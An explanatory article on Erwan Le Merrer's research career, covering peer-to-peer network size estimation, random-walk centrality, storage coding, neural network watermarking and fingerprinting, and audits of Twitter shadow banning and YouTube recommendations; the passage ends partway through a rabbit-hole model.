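# Erwan Le Merrer's career from distributed systems to algorithm auditing

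## Doctoral research in Rennes on networks that nobody sees whole

Erwan Le Merrer is a computer scientist in the ARTISHAU team in Brittany, part of Inria, the French national research institute for computing. He studies algorithm audits, which are outside tests of whether a deployed algorithm has a stated property, such as equal treatment of two groups. The algorithm is usually a black box, meaning that the auditor can observe its inputs and outputs but not its code, model or data. On his home page, Le Merrer sums up the question as "what can or cannot be audited/evaluated, and how". He also leads the scientific council of the Société Informatique de France, the country's computing society, and is president of a Breton association that promotes free software for mail and hosting.

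Le Merrer came to auditing from research on peer-to-peer networks, the subject of his 2007 doctorate. After the doctorate he did industrial research at Technicolor, the media-technology company formerly named Thomson, and later moved to Inria. The dblp page *Erwan Le Merrer*, part of the main computer-science bibliography, shows roughly when he changed subject. His first papers, in 2006, include two on counting the machines in a network. Much of his work from 2011 to 2014 is on peer-to-peer backup and file storage. In 2016 he published an attempt to reverse-engineer a ranking service, and in 2021 a conference paper on "shadow banning" on Twitter.

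Anne-Marie Kermarrec, then a research director at Inria and now a professor at EPFL in Lausanne, supervised the doctorate. Kermarrec's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Le Merrer among the students who graduated under her in 2007, without the title of the thesis or the source of its funding. There is a hint about the funding in a paper from the year before. Le Merrer, Kermarrec and Massoulié (2006), in *Peer to peer size estimation in large and dynamic networks*, give two affiliations for him: the research centre of France Telecom in Lannion, and IRISA, the computer-science laboratory in Rennes. A double affiliation of this kind often means that a company is paying for part of a doctorate, though neither document settles the point. (Bibliographies also list a Rennes thesis of 2016, which is probably his habilitation, the French qualification to supervise doctorates.)

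In a peer-to-peer network, machines serve one another directly, with no central server that keeps track of them all. The file-sharing systems Gnutella and Kazaa worked this way in the 2000s, as did Skype calls. Each machine keeps a short list of other machines it can contact, called its neighbours, and the number of neighbours is its degree. Together these lists form the overlay, a logical graph of which machines can contact which, on top of the physical network, and no machine holds a full copy of it.

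This arrangement lets a network grow very large, but it makes it hard to answer simple questions, such as how many participants there are. The servers behind Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, could keep track of the participants, but nobody in Gnutella could. Yet many protocols need that number as an input. Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2011) point out in *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* that a gossip protocol, in which machines spread news by passing it to a few others, uses the size of the network to decide how many others each machine should tell.

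Le Merrer's doctoral work relied on the random walk, a message that hops repeatedly from one node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each machine needs only a list of its own neighbours.

### Counting machines with random walks

The central paper is *Peer counting and sampling in overlay networks*, which Laurent Massoulié, Le Merrer, Kermarrec and Ayalvadi Ganesh presented in 2006 at PODC, a leading conference on the theory of distributed computing. A journal version followed in 2007. The paper describes two ways to estimate N, the number of machines in the network.

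In the first, Random Tour, a machine sends out a message that wanders from machine to machine until it returns. The message keeps a running total, adding 1 divided by the degree of each machine it visits, including the starting one. When it returns, the starting machine multiplies the total by its own degree to get the estimate.

This works because a plain random walk, over a long run, visits machines in proportion to their degree. If the starting machine has degree d, the message makes on average k/d visits to any given machine of degree k before it returns. Each visit adds 1/k, so the machine contributes 1/d on average, whatever its degree. N machines therefore contribute N/d on average, and multiplying by d gives N.

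In a network of three machines in a row, a tour from the middle machine goes to one end and straight back, so the total is 1/2 + 1, and doubling it gives exactly 3. From an end machine, half of all tours turn back at the middle and give an estimate of 1.5. A quarter give 3, an eighth give 4.5, and so on. The average is still 3, but the estimate from a single tour can be far off.

Tours are also long. The average number of hops equals the sum of all degrees in the network divided by the degree of the starting machine, so a machine of average degree waits about N hops for one noisy estimate. *Graph Size Estimation* (2012) leaves methods of this type out of its comparison as very inefficient, because they often need a sample comparable in size to the graph itself. *Two Algorithms for Network Size Estimation for Master/Slave Ad Hoc Networks* (2009) does use Random Tour, adapting it to wireless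 networks in which some devices coordinate others. Its version of the message collects the devices' roles as well as their degrees.

The second method, Sample&Collide, starts from the birthday paradox: among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday already exceeds one half. Repeats turn up early when the pool is small and late when it is large, so the timing of repeats gives away the size of the pool. If a machine draws C others uniformly at random, it has about C²/2 pairs of draws, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The expected number of repeats L is therefore about C²/2N, which gives

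N ≈ C²/2L.

With 2,000 samples and 10 repeats, the estimate is 4,000,000 divided by 20, or 200,000 machines.

An earlier technique from Stanford stopped at the first repeat, where the formula reduces to C²/2. The timing of a single repeat is mostly luck, so the typical error is as large as the estimate itself. Sample&Collide continues until it reaches a preset number of repeats, L, which reduces the typical relative error to about 1/√L. It also needs far fewer samples than averaging many runs of the older technique. In a network of 100,000 machines, ten runs to a first repeat take nearly 4,000 samples in all, while one run to the tenth repeat takes about 1,400.

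All of this depends on drawing machines uniformly, but a plain random walk favours well-connected machines. The sampler corrects this bias with a timer. The machine requesting a sample sets the timer to a value T and passes it to a random neighbour. Each machine that receives it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, subtracts −log(U) divided by its number of neighbours, and forwards the message to a random neighbour if any time remains. If the timer has run out, that machine becomes the sample and sends back its identifier. Well-connected machines receive the message more often but use up less time on average per visit, and the two effects cancel. T must be large enough that the sample barely depends on where the walk started. How large depends on the shape of the overlay, because a bottleneck can keep a walk on one side of the network for a long time.

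Le Merrer and two of his three co-authors then tested Sample&Collide in simulation against two rival approaches. In HopsSampling, one machine spreads a message through the network, and the others are less likely to reply the farther they are from it. In Aggregation, one machine starts with the value 1 and all the others with 0, and random pairs of neighbours keep averaging their values until every machine holds roughly 1/N. The results below are for an overlay of 100,000 machines.

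| Method | Setting | Error | Messages per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample&Collide | 200 repeats, single run | ±10% | 0.5 million |
| HopsSampling | average of last 10 runs | −20% | 2.5 million |
| Sample&Collide | 200 repeats, average of last 10 runs | ±4% | 5 million |
| Aggregation | 50 rounds | −1% | 10 million |

The figure of ±10 per cent is a little generous, since Le Merrer and colleagues also observed some peaks of 10 to 20 per cent. The number of messages agrees well with the theory. Reaching 200 repeats among 100,000 machines takes about 6,300 samples. With T set to 10 and an average degree of 7.2, each sample takes about 72 hops and a reply, which makes about 460,000 messages, against roughly 480,000 in the simulation. Stopping at 10 repeats reduced this to about 100,000 messages, with a typical error near 30 per cent by the 1/√L rule, though some purposes need only an order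 of magnitude.

The gap in the number of messages widens as networks grow. Aggregation involves every machine in every round, so its message count rises in proportion to N, while the number of samples in Sample&Collide rises only with the square root of N. By the same arithmetic, a million machines would take around 1.5 million messages with Sample&Collide and 100 million with Aggregation. But Aggregation has the advantage of giving every machine the answer, whereas Sample&Collide gives it only to the machine that requested it.

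Real peer-to-peer networks change constantly, so the simulations also removed a quarter of the machines at once, and in other runs let the population gradually grow or shrink by half. Sample&Collide followed these changes closely. Aggregation coped with growth but broke down once about 30 per cent of the machines had left, probably because the overlay was becoming disconnected and the averages could no longer spread. HopsSampling followed the changes but underestimated the number of machines throughout, apparently in part because its opening message never reached about 11 per cent of them.

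The researchers who ran the comparison had invented one of the three methods, although they first reproduced the published results of the other two and consulted the HopsSampling team about its settings. Their simulator counted messages but did not model delays or lost packets, so it could not compare speed, and they thought HopsSampling would probably have been the fastest.

Sample&Collide also assumes that the machines follow the protocol. Each machine on the route subtracts from the timer itself, and the chosen machine reports its own identifier, so a dishonest machine could interfere with the sample. Other researchers took up the problem of hostile participants. *Efficient and Secure Decentralized Network Size* warns that malicious machines could significantly skew the estimates of existing methods for structured networks, where each machine's identifier determines its place in the overlay.

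### Ranking nodes by the irregularity of a walk

How a random walk returns to a node also depends on the node's position in the graph, and Le Merrer's next project used this to find the nodes that keep a network connected. His co-authors were Kermarrec, Bruno Sericola and Gilles Trédan. Trédan was finishing his own doctorate at Rennes, *Structures et systèmes répartis* (2009), and later became Le Merrer's long-term research partner. *Centralité du second ordre* (Kermarrec, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2009), an Inria report, describes the method, which the journal *Computer Communications* published in 2011.

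Centrality measures rate how important a node is to its graph. The best known, betweenness, is the share of shortest paths that run through a node. It is low for a node on a slightly longer route between two clusters, even though traffic would need that route if the shortest one failed. The physicist Mark Newman had fixed this defect by replacing shortest paths with random walks, but his calculation requires the whole graph, which nobody in a peer-to-peer network has.

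Second order centrality needs one random walk that never stops. Each node records the number of steps between the walk's visits and computes the standard deviation of these return times. A lower standard deviation indicates a more important node.

Suppose, for example, that a single link joins two dense clusters. While the walk is in the left cluster, it visits an ordinary node there fairly often. Once it crosses the link, it may not return to that node for thousands of steps. It visits the nodes at either end of the link more regularly, because it must pass through them each time it changes sides.

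As with counting, a plain random walk would distort the result because it visits high-degree nodes more often. The algorithm corrects for this with the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule. The node that holds the walk picks a neighbour at random and compares degrees. If the neighbour's degree is no higher than its own, the walk moves there. Otherwise, the walk moves with a probability equal to the node's own degree divided by the neighbour's, or stays put for that step. In the long run the walk visits all n nodes equally often, so the average return time is n steps for every node. Since the average doesn't depend on a node's position, the method uses the spread of return times, which is the "second order" in its name.

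The smallest useful example is again three nodes in a row, where the average return time is three steps for each node. From the middle, the walk steps to one of the ends, and at each later step it has an even chance of coming back. The return takes two steps half of the time, three steps a quarter of the time, and so on, which gives a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. For an end node, half of the returns take a single step because the walk stays where it is, but others include a long stay at the far end, and the standard deviation is √14, about 3.74. The middle node's is lower, so it counts as the more central.

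The same figures also describe the network as a whole. In a ring of n nodes, every node has a standard deviation of √(n(n−1)(n−2)/3), and in a complete graph, where every node is linked to every other, it is √((n−1)(n−2)). For a thousand nodes, that is about 18,230 steps against 998, although the average return time is the same in both. Kermarrec and colleagues also calculated the values for less regular graphs of a thousand nodes. In a random graph, they lay between about 1,000 and 1,500. In two random clusters joined by one link, they were around three times as high, and the two nodes on the link had distinctly lower values than the rest, near 3,250.

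Two nodes can even determine whether they belong to the same cluster by merging their records of the walk, without a map of the network. Suppose the walk spends 2,000 steps in one cluster, then 2,000 in the other, and then returns. A node in the first cluster has a gap of about 2,000 steps in its record. Merging that record with one from a node in the second cluster fills the gap, and the standard deviation drops sharply. If both nodes are in the same cluster, the gap remains.

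The method makes three strong assumptions, which Kermarrec and colleagues state: the graph is connected, it does not change while the algorithm runs, and the walk never gets lost. The second and third are hard to meet in a peer-to-peer network, where a machine can switch off at any moment and lose the message it holds.

Knowing when to stop is harder. A node in the left cluster may record dozens of short, regular returns before the walk first crosses the link. Until then, its estimate of its own centrality would be far too high, and its record would contain no sign of the other half of the network. To reach every node, a plain walk needs from about n ln n steps in a complete graph to 4n³/27 in the worst case. For a thousand nodes, that is roughly 7,000 to 148 million steps. The authors expected realistic networks to be far from the worst case, and in their simulations of four such graphs,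 the values came close to the theoretical ones within a million steps. They also noted that a node could use a rough estimate of n to calculate how long it might have to wait. Sample&Collide addresses the problem of estimating n.

Second order centrality is now available as *second_order_centrality* in NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing graphs. According to the documentation, lower values still mean higher centrality, which can confuse users of other measures. The source file, NetworkX (2015), carries a copyright line of Thomson Licensing, a company in the Technicolor group. The code computes the standard deviations directly from the formula in the 2011 article instead of running a random walk. The computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so it suits only small graphs. It also requires the complete graph as input, whereas the original algorithm was designed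 to work without it.

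## Industrial research at Technicolor and the first tests of black boxes

Le Merrer probably joined Technicolor in 2011 or shortly before. He began publishing that year, according to dblp, with Gilles Straub, Nicolas Le Scouarnec and Alexandre van Kempen, who became his regular co-authors at the company. The first firm date is June 2012, when *Clustered Network Coding for Maintenance in Practical Storage Systems* (Kermarrec, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2012) listed Technicolor as his affiliation.

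His post between the doctorate and Technicolor is uncertain. He wrote his 2008 and 2009 papers with Kermarrec, Trédan and others, and dblp lists none for 2010. The patent site Trea lists three of his applications that were published in 2008 and belonged to France Telecom. Patent offices usually publish an application about eighteen months after the first filing, so these probably date from his doctorate. They also make it more likely that France Telecom paid for part of the doctorate.

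The date of his departure is also approximate. A paper from April 2017 lists him at Technicolor. Another paper was first released that November, and its revised version, which cites work from 2019, lists him at Inria. His patents don't narrow the date, because the company's applications continued to appear for years. The latest application on Trea's list, on choosing a recommendation algorithm, appeared in February 2021 and belongs to InterDigital, which took over Technicolor's research.

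The laboratory was in Cesson-Sévigné, on the edge of Rennes, and had close ties to Inria. Le Scouarnec, for example, wrote a doctorate on a Technicolor grant with Kermarrec as supervisor. Many of the group's papers apply peer-to-peer ideas to equipment in people's homes. Two are about backup systems that store data temporarily on home gateways, the boxes that connect a household to the internet. Another is about phones that transfer their uploads to the gateway.

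### Repairing archives of rarely read data

The group's best-known result concerns data centres, where machines fail regularly and operators therefore store data redundantly. The simplest way is to keep three copies of each file, which protects against the loss of any two but takes three times the disk space. An erasure code uses disk space more efficiently. It divides a file into k chunks, computes n coded blocks of the same size from them, and stores each block on a different machine. Any k blocks are enough to recover the file. With k = 16 and n = 32, the blocks take up twice the space of the original file, and the file survives the loss of any 16 machines.

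The drawback is that repair uses a lot of bandwidth and computation. With standard Reed–Solomon codes, a replacement machine must download k blocks, decode the whole file and re-encode the missing block. For a 1 GB file with k = 16, it downloads 1 GB to restore a block of about 64 MB, and it must repeat the process for every other file that had a block on the failed machine.

Kermarrec, Le Merrer, Straub and van Kempen found a way to repair two files at a time. They divided the machines into fixed clusters of n and kept all the blocks of a file within one cluster, so that every machine in a cluster held a block of each file stored there. They also used a random code, in which each block is a sum of the file's chunks, each multiplied by a random coefficient. Any k such blocks are almost certainly enough to recover the file, so the replacement machine can store a new random combination instead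 of recreating the lost block exactly.

Suppose the failed machine held a block of file X and a block of file Y. The replacement contacts k + 1 of the surviving machines. Each multiplies its X block and its Y block by random numbers and sends the sum of the results, which is no larger than a single block. The replacement then multiplies the k + 1 sums by numbers chosen so that the Y parts cancel when it adds them up. Y has k chunks, so finding these multipliers means solving k equations with k + 1 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution. The result is a new block of X. A second set of multipliers cancels the X parts and gives a new block of Y.

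The replacement thus downloads k + 1 blocks instead of 2k, without decoding either file. This saves a quarter of the traffic when k = 2 and nearly half when k = 16. Larger groups of files would save less. Three files together need 2k + 1 blocks instead of 3k, a saving of at most a third.

Kermarrec and colleagues tested the method on 33 machines of Grid'5000, a French research platform, with files of 1 GB and k = 16. The table shows what it took to replace a machine that held data from ten files.

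| Method | Data downloaded | Download time | Total repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 10 GB | 154 s | 154 s |
| Reed–Solomon repair | 10 GB | 95 s | 1,620 s |
| Clustered network coding | 5.3 GB | 64 s | 165 s |

Clustered coding was thus about as fast as plain copying and needed only two-thirds of the disk space of three copies. It was much faster than Reed–Solomon repair mostly because it avoided decoding, since downloading took only 6 per cent of the Reed–Solomon repair time. The team had written its own coding library in Java, and a faster decoder would narrow the gap without changing the amount of data downloaded.

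The random code also helps when the system wrongly declares a machine dead. If the machine comes back after the repair, its old blocks differ from the new ones and add to the redundancy. With Reed–Solomon codes, the old blocks would duplicate the new ones and be almost useless.

The final version, *Archiving cold data in warehouses with clustered network coding*, appeared in 2014 at EuroSys, a leading conference on computer systems, with Le Scouarnec and Fabien André as additional authors. Cold data is data that people rarely read. In October 2015, nmittal (2015) announced on the website of a Rennes research team, in *ASAP is laureate of Prix La Recherche 2015 in the ICT category*, that the paper had won a prize from the French science magazine *La Recherche*.

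Le Merrer reports eight granted patents and about 39 pending applications on an undated page of his website. Trea shows only six grants, on subjects including data replication and secure access to web services. His 2016 Rennes thesis, probably his habilitation, is titled *Structuring Overlays for Distributed Computing: from Edge-Devices to the Clouds*. Edge devices are machines at the outer ends of the internet, such as home computers and gateways, so the title covers both his peer-to-peer and his data-centre work.

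### Training neural networks on home devices

Le Merrer next asked whether edge devices could train a neural network together. His co-authors were Corentin Hardy, who worked at both Technicolor and Inria, and Bruno Sericola, with whom he had developed second order centrality.

Usually, a central server holds the current model. Each worker machine fetches a copy, uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change, and sends the changes back. This traffic is hardly a concern inside a data centre. In *Distributed deep learning on edge-devices*, Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola (2017) measured it for 200 workers training a model to recognise handwritten digits. Each worker held only 3.9 MB of data, but the server received about a terabyte of updates before the model was accurate.

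Their method, AdaComp, reduces this traffic by having each worker send only the largest changes in each layer of the network. It also deals with stale updates, which arise because other workers keep changing the model while a slow one is still computing. Earlier methods scaled down an entire late update according to how many others had arrived in the meantime. AdaComp counts only the updates that changed the same parameter. If 50 updates have arrived but only two of them changed a particular parameter, the server divides the new change to that parameter by 2 instead of 50.

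For one network, AdaComp cut the data sent to the server by a factor of 191 while preserving accuracy. Hardy and colleagues tested it on emulated devices, not real machines in people's homes. The work won the best paper award at the IEEE conference NCA in 2017.

### Reverse-engineering rankings and recommendations

By then Le Merrer had started to study black boxes. Klout, PeerIndex and similar services ranked people on social networks by influence and kept their formulas secret. *Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2016) examined how much of such a formula a user could work out. The user can create new profiles and link them together, but can't see the whole network and sees only the order of the profiles, not their scores.

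Suppose first that the service uses one of five standard centrality measures: degree, eccentricity, betweenness, PageRank or closeness. Le Merrer and Trédan designed a group of five linked profiles that each measure ranks in a different order. For example, the first two profiles tie for top place by degree, but the first ranks above the second by betweenness and below it by PageRank. The user only has to create the five profiles, attach them to the network and look at the ranking.

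A real formula may well combine several measures. To find their weights, the user creates identical profiles, changes each in a different way, and counts how many small changes it takes to match a large one. Suppose a small change adds 1 to a profile's degree, and a large one adds 1 to its degree and 6 to its betweenness. If four small changes match one large one, then 3 units of degree count as much as 6 of betweenness, so degree has twice the weight. The user can learn only such ratios from rankings, but multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change the ranking.

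Le Merrer and Trédan tested this in a simulated network of 1,000 nodes, with a formula that combined degree and clustering, a measure of how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. The estimates showed no apparent bias and became more precise as the user created more profiles. They did not try the method on Klout or any other real service.

The method has limits even in principle. The user must guess in advance which measures the formula might contain, and can never prove that a particular measure plays no part. If 100 posts don't change a profile's rank, the user learns only that posts count for very little. The operator can also defend itself by choosing measures that are hard to tell apart, which forces the user to create enough fake profiles to attract attention.

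The following year, Le Merrer and Trédan (2017) collected data from a real platform, YouTube, for *The topological face of recommendation*. Starting from a Lady Gaga video, their program followed all 19 recommendations on each page to a depth of four clicks, which would have led to 137,561 pages if none had repeated. It found 14,121 pages when it browsed as a new user and 8,786 as a returning user. The returning user's recommendations also formed three clusters instead of seven. Le Merrer and Trédan inferred that YouTube was concentrating on what it expected a known user to like, and offering a new user more variety to learn about them. The study compared a single pair of crawls from one video, so its results are more an illustration than a measurement.

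Le Merrer and Trédan then tried to detect biased recommendations, which a platform adds for its own reasons, such as profit. Ordinary recommendations tend to link similar videos. The two researchers expected biased ones to link videos that are far apart, creating shortcuts through the graph. They therefore ranked links by betweenness, here the share of shortest paths that run through a link.

YouTube doesn't publish which links are biased, so they checked the results against the label "Recommended for you", which appeared on about 20 per cent of the recommendations. The links with the highest betweenness all had the label, and close to half of the 4,491 labelled links appeared early in the ranking. But the label openly marks personalisation, so the experiment does not establish that the method can find hidden commercial or political bias. A platform could also favour videos similar to the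 one on screen without creating shortcuts. The researchers argued that users would be unlikely to regard such recommendations as biased.

### Recognising a stolen neural network

The third of these early projects concerned a company that suspects a competitor's online service is running a stolen copy of a neural network the company trained. Earlier researchers had hidden a watermark in a network's weights, but reading it requires access to those weights. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, developed a watermark that the owner can check just by sending images to the service.

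The method works near the network's decision frontiers, where a small change to an image is enough to change the answer. It has four steps:

1. The owner takes images that the network classifies correctly and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error.
2. From the results, the owner picks a secret key of, say, 100 images. The network now misclassifies half of them, and still classifies the other half correctly.
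3. The owner trains the network a little further, until it classifies the whole key correctly. This moves the frontier around the first half, while the second half keeps it from moving too much.
4. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it the key and counts the wrong answers.

A marked network makes no errors on the key, but a thief may have altered the network, so the test has to allow some. To set the limit, Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that an unmarked network has an even chance of getting each image right. Its number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, and they chose the limit so that an unmarked network would be wrongly flagged less than 5 per cent of the time. With a key of 100 images, a service is flagged if it makes fewer than 42 errors, which an unmarked network would do about 4.4 per cent of the time. With a key of 20, it is flagged if it makes fewer than 6.

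Le Merrer and colleagues tried the method on three types of network that recognise handwritten digits. Marking a simple network with 100 images reduced its accuracy by 0.8 per cent on average, and marking had almost no effect on a recurrent network's accuracy. The coin-tossing assumption did not always hold when the shifts to the pixels were small. Some unmarked networks also classified enough of the key correctly that the owner would have accused an innocent service. These false alarms disappeared with the largest shifts tried.

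The researchers also tried to remove the watermark while keeping the network's accuracy at 95 per cent or more. Setting 75 per cent of the weights to zero in a convolutional network, the standard type for images, caused about 4 errors in 100. But setting half the weights to zero in the recurrent network caused about 60 errors and defeated the test every time, while accuracy stayed at 98.7 per cent. Another form of compression removed the mark from the simple network in most trials. A thief without the key can't tell whether such an attack has worked, which may be some deterrent.

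The method also assumes that the thief has copied the network exactly before altering it. A competitor can instead train an imitation on the service's answers, and Le Merrer and colleagues left that case to future work.

Le Merrer has returned to the problem several times since. In 2019 he and Trédan studied how an owner can use queries to detect tampering with a deployed network, with their own watermarking as one test case. Later work moved to fingerprinting, which identifies a network by its characteristic answers without modifying it. *FBI* (2022), by Thibault Maho, Teddy Furon and Le Merrer, does this with ordinary images. With 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detected 95.2 per cent of stolen models, against 66.9 per cent for IP-Guard, a method that uses images altered to lie near the frontier. Even ordinary images picked at random were enough to detect 79.4 per cent.

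*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2025, went further in this direction with a very simple test. The test is named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. Good models give the same correct answers, so the owner queries the suspect model only with images that the owner's model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes.

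For example, suppose the owner's model is right on 90 per cent of images, an unrelated model is right on 95 per cent, and the two disagree on 12 per cent. A random image then distinguishes them only 12 per cent of the time. When they disagree and the owner's model is right, the other must be wrong, which can happen on at most 5 per cent of images. They therefore disagree on at least 7 per cent of images where the owner's model is wrong. Since the owner's model gets 10 per cent of images wrong, an image from that group distinguishes the two at least 70 per cent of the time.

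On two benchmarks, this simple test did about as well as the best published methods, most of which are much more complex. This may be partly because the benchmarks are too easy, and Godinot and colleagues called for harder ones. Still, the result weakens the case for searching near the decision frontier, an approach that Le Merrer helped introduce in 2017 and that had come to dominate the field.

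Researchers have extended the same ideas to graphs, which are often valuable data. *Fast&Fourier* (2025) treats a graph's table of links as an image and hides the watermark in the table's Fourier transform, which represents it as a sum of waves. *Robust Fingerprinting of Graphs With Fing* (Drosis, Bourrée, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at owners who share a graph and want to check whether the recipients pass it on or modify it. Le Merrer lists this paper among his own, and it won the best paper award at SRDS 2025, a conference on reliable distributed systems.

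## The move to Inria and audits of Twitter and YouTube with Gilles Trédan

Le Merrer left Technicolor for Inria after April 2017 and probably before October 2019, when *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) listed his affiliation as Inria. The paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2020, concludes that a remote service's explanation of a decision does not by itself prove how the service made it. An IRISA notice about the article lists him in WIDE, an Inria team in Rennes that worked on distributed systems.

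Trédan works in Toulouse at LAAS, a laboratory of the French national research organisation CNRS. He and Le Merrer have published together since 2008. They first worked on peer-to-peer networks, including second order centrality, and began publishing on black boxes in 2016. In *shadow ban la menace fantome*, an interview with anmaai (2023), they explain that the crucial part of their work is comparing what a black box's operators say about it with the traces it leaves.

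Le Merrer also kept working with Kermarrec, his former supervisor. In 2021, Inria selected their project AUDITA for its associate team scheme, which pays for three years of exchanges and workshops with a laboratory abroad, in this case Kermarrec's at EPFL. Inria's project page, *AUDITA* (2021), lists two aims: to classify the audits that are feasible, and to design audit algorithms for recommendation systems.

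### Testing Twitter's explanation for shadow bans

Shadow banning means limiting the visibility of a user's account or posts without telling the user. It became a political issue in July 2018, when Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of several Republican members of the US Congress. Gizmodo's *Twitter responds to claims of shadow banning* quotes the company, which blamed an "issue" with search suggestions that it had since resolved. Twitter said the problem had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum, and later called it a bug. Two of its executives also wrote "We do not shadow ban" in a post that *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (mjtsai, 2018) reproduces in part.

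Le Merrer, Trédan and Benoît Morgan examined whether a bug could explain such restrictions in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), which they presented at the networking conference INFOCOM in 2021. They looked for three restrictions that users could already check for on the website shadowban.eu. Under a suggestion ban, Twitter never suggests the account when someone starts typing its name. A search ban hides the profile even from an exact search. A ghost ban hides some of the account's posts, including public replies.

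Their program could check about 100 profiles a second, and in April 2020 they used it to test about 2.5 million accounts. They started from four populations: random users, celebrities, members of the French parliament, and bots. The program retrieved the accounts involved in each starting account's last 33 interactions, then did the same for those accounts, to build a graph of who interacted with whom around each starting account.

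In the random population, an average of 2.34 per cent of accounts had a restriction. The researchers then accepted Twitter's explanation that a bug was responsible, and assumed that it affected each account independently with that probability. A group of 33 accounts would then contain 0.8 restricted accounts on average, and only about one group in a thousand would contain five or more.

The real clusters were far denser. One account in the slides of Le Merrer's talk *Antagonistic audits of AIs* had 703 neighbours, of which 45.4 per cent, or about 319, had a restriction. A bug that hit accounts independently would have affected about 16. The probability of such a cluster arising that way is around 10⁻³¹⁵. A search through thousands of groups should turn up a few one-in-a-thousand clusters by chance, but no realistic amount of searching would turn up this one.

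The second hypothesis was that bans spread through the network like an infection. In a contagion model, a few accounts start with a ban, and each ban may then pass to the accounts they interact with. If the probability of passing to each neighbour were 10 per cent, for example, a single banned account with 33 neighbours would lead to about three more bans, and a group with five would no longer be surprising. The observed clusters fitted this model better than a bug affecting accounts independently. One of the study's main findings, as Gabriel Nicholas reports in his *Atlantic* essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, was that accounts that had interacted with a banned account were nearly four times more likely to be banned themselves.

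The test makes it very implausible that a bug hit accounts independently of one another, but it does not show that Twitter intended to restrict anyone, because a bug can also affect related accounts together. Twitter had said that the 2018 problem with the Republican politicians had more to do with how other people interacted with their accounts than with the accounts themselves, and a faulty signal based on such interactions would produce clusters of restricted accounts.

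The contagion model doesn't show that bans pass from one account to another, either. Accounts that behave alike often interact, so a spam filter could restrict a whole group of spammers while evaluating each account separately. There is some evidence for this explanation. In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) checked about 25,000 US accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadow bans were relatively rare and more likely to affect accounts that behaved like bots.

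Twitter and the researchers also defined shadow banning differently. The company's post defined it as deliberately making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it". An account missing from search suggestions doesn't meet this definition, because anyone can still go directly to its profile. Twitter's denial could therefore be literally true even though the restrictions were real.

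Le Merrer also reports in the slides that Twitter withdrew its post after the study, and that the matter was raised in the European Parliament. His website gives the title of a parliamentary question about censorship and shadow banning, which he says cited the paper as evidence. He is the only source for both claims. Even if Twitter did remove the post, the study may not have been the reason. The company declined to comment for Nicholas's essay. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company, by then renamed X, began to acknowledge practices such as shadow banning in its terms in 2024.

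### YouTube and the 2022 presidential election

Le Merrer and Trédan then returned to YouTube, where their 2017 study had compared only two crawls. This time they worked with Ali Yesilkanat of Inria and used bots that imitated viewers. They first asked whether YouTube's political recommendations followed the polls before the 2022 French presidential election.

From 17 January to 10 April, the day of the first round, the researchers ran about 180 bots a day. Each bot started without cookies, so that YouTube had no history for it. It opened the French national news category, watched a random video, and then watched the next four that YouTube played automatically. The researchers searched the transcripts for the names of the twelve candidates. Whenever a sentence mentioned a candidate, they added the sentence's duration to that candidate's exposure time. They then calculated each candidate's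 share of the day's total.

Le Merrer, Trédan and Yesilkanat report in *Les Recommandations de YouTube Prédisent les Sondages* that these shares differed from the polls by 3.24 percentage points on average. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because it includes minor candidates for whom a large error was hardly possible. Nathalie Arthaud's share, for example, was off by only 0.3 points, but she won just 0.56 per cent of the vote. The average error was 5.8 points for the five most prominent candidates, and it reached 8.7 for Marine Le Pen. The method consistently underestimated Le Pen's support, and it overestimated Éric Zemmour's.

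Exposure on the final day differed from the election result by 1.93 points on average, compared with 1.11 for the last polls. Giving each candidate a twelfth of the vote would have produced an error of about 8 points.

Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that YouTube picks up a signal related to the one pollsters measure, but from many more people. Nearly 50 million people in France used the site each month in 2021. But news programmes also give more time to candidates who poll well, and this alone could produce much of the match. The method also counts hostile and friendly mentions the same way, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations influenced voters, or even whether YouTube favoured a candidate.

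### Making rabbit holes measurable

In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Trédan and Yesilkanat (2023) used the same kind of bot for a larger study of rabbit holes, the narrow feeds into which personalised recommendations may draw a user. Earlier researchers had mostly defined rabbit holes by their consequences, such as radicalisation, and had labelled videos by hand. Many had also collected recommendations that YouTube did not personalise. Le Merrer and his colleagues wanted a definition that a program could check without knowing what the videos were about.

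Between 18 February and 22 March 2022, they collected 16.4 million recommendations in two experiments. The first tested whether YouTube personalised its recommendations to bots. In 533 runs of 20 videos, some bots watched popular children's channels and others watched random videos from the welcome page. The researchers labelled each recommended video as a children's video if it was available on YouTube Kids, the separate service for children, and as adult if it was not.

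At the start, 93.7 per cent of recommendations were for adult videos. That share did not change for bots that watched random videos, but it fell to 41.5 per cent for bots that watched children's channels. Most of the change came within the first three videos, so the second experiment used shorter runs of five videos.

Le Merrer and colleagues built a simple model to explain how a rabbit hole could form. Its catalogue contains 1,000 videos, 100 of them in a narrow category B. The recommender stores the last ten videos a user watched. If three of them were from B, each new recommendation has a 30 per cent chance of being from B. The user always watches one of the recommended videos, which then replaces the oldest in the history.

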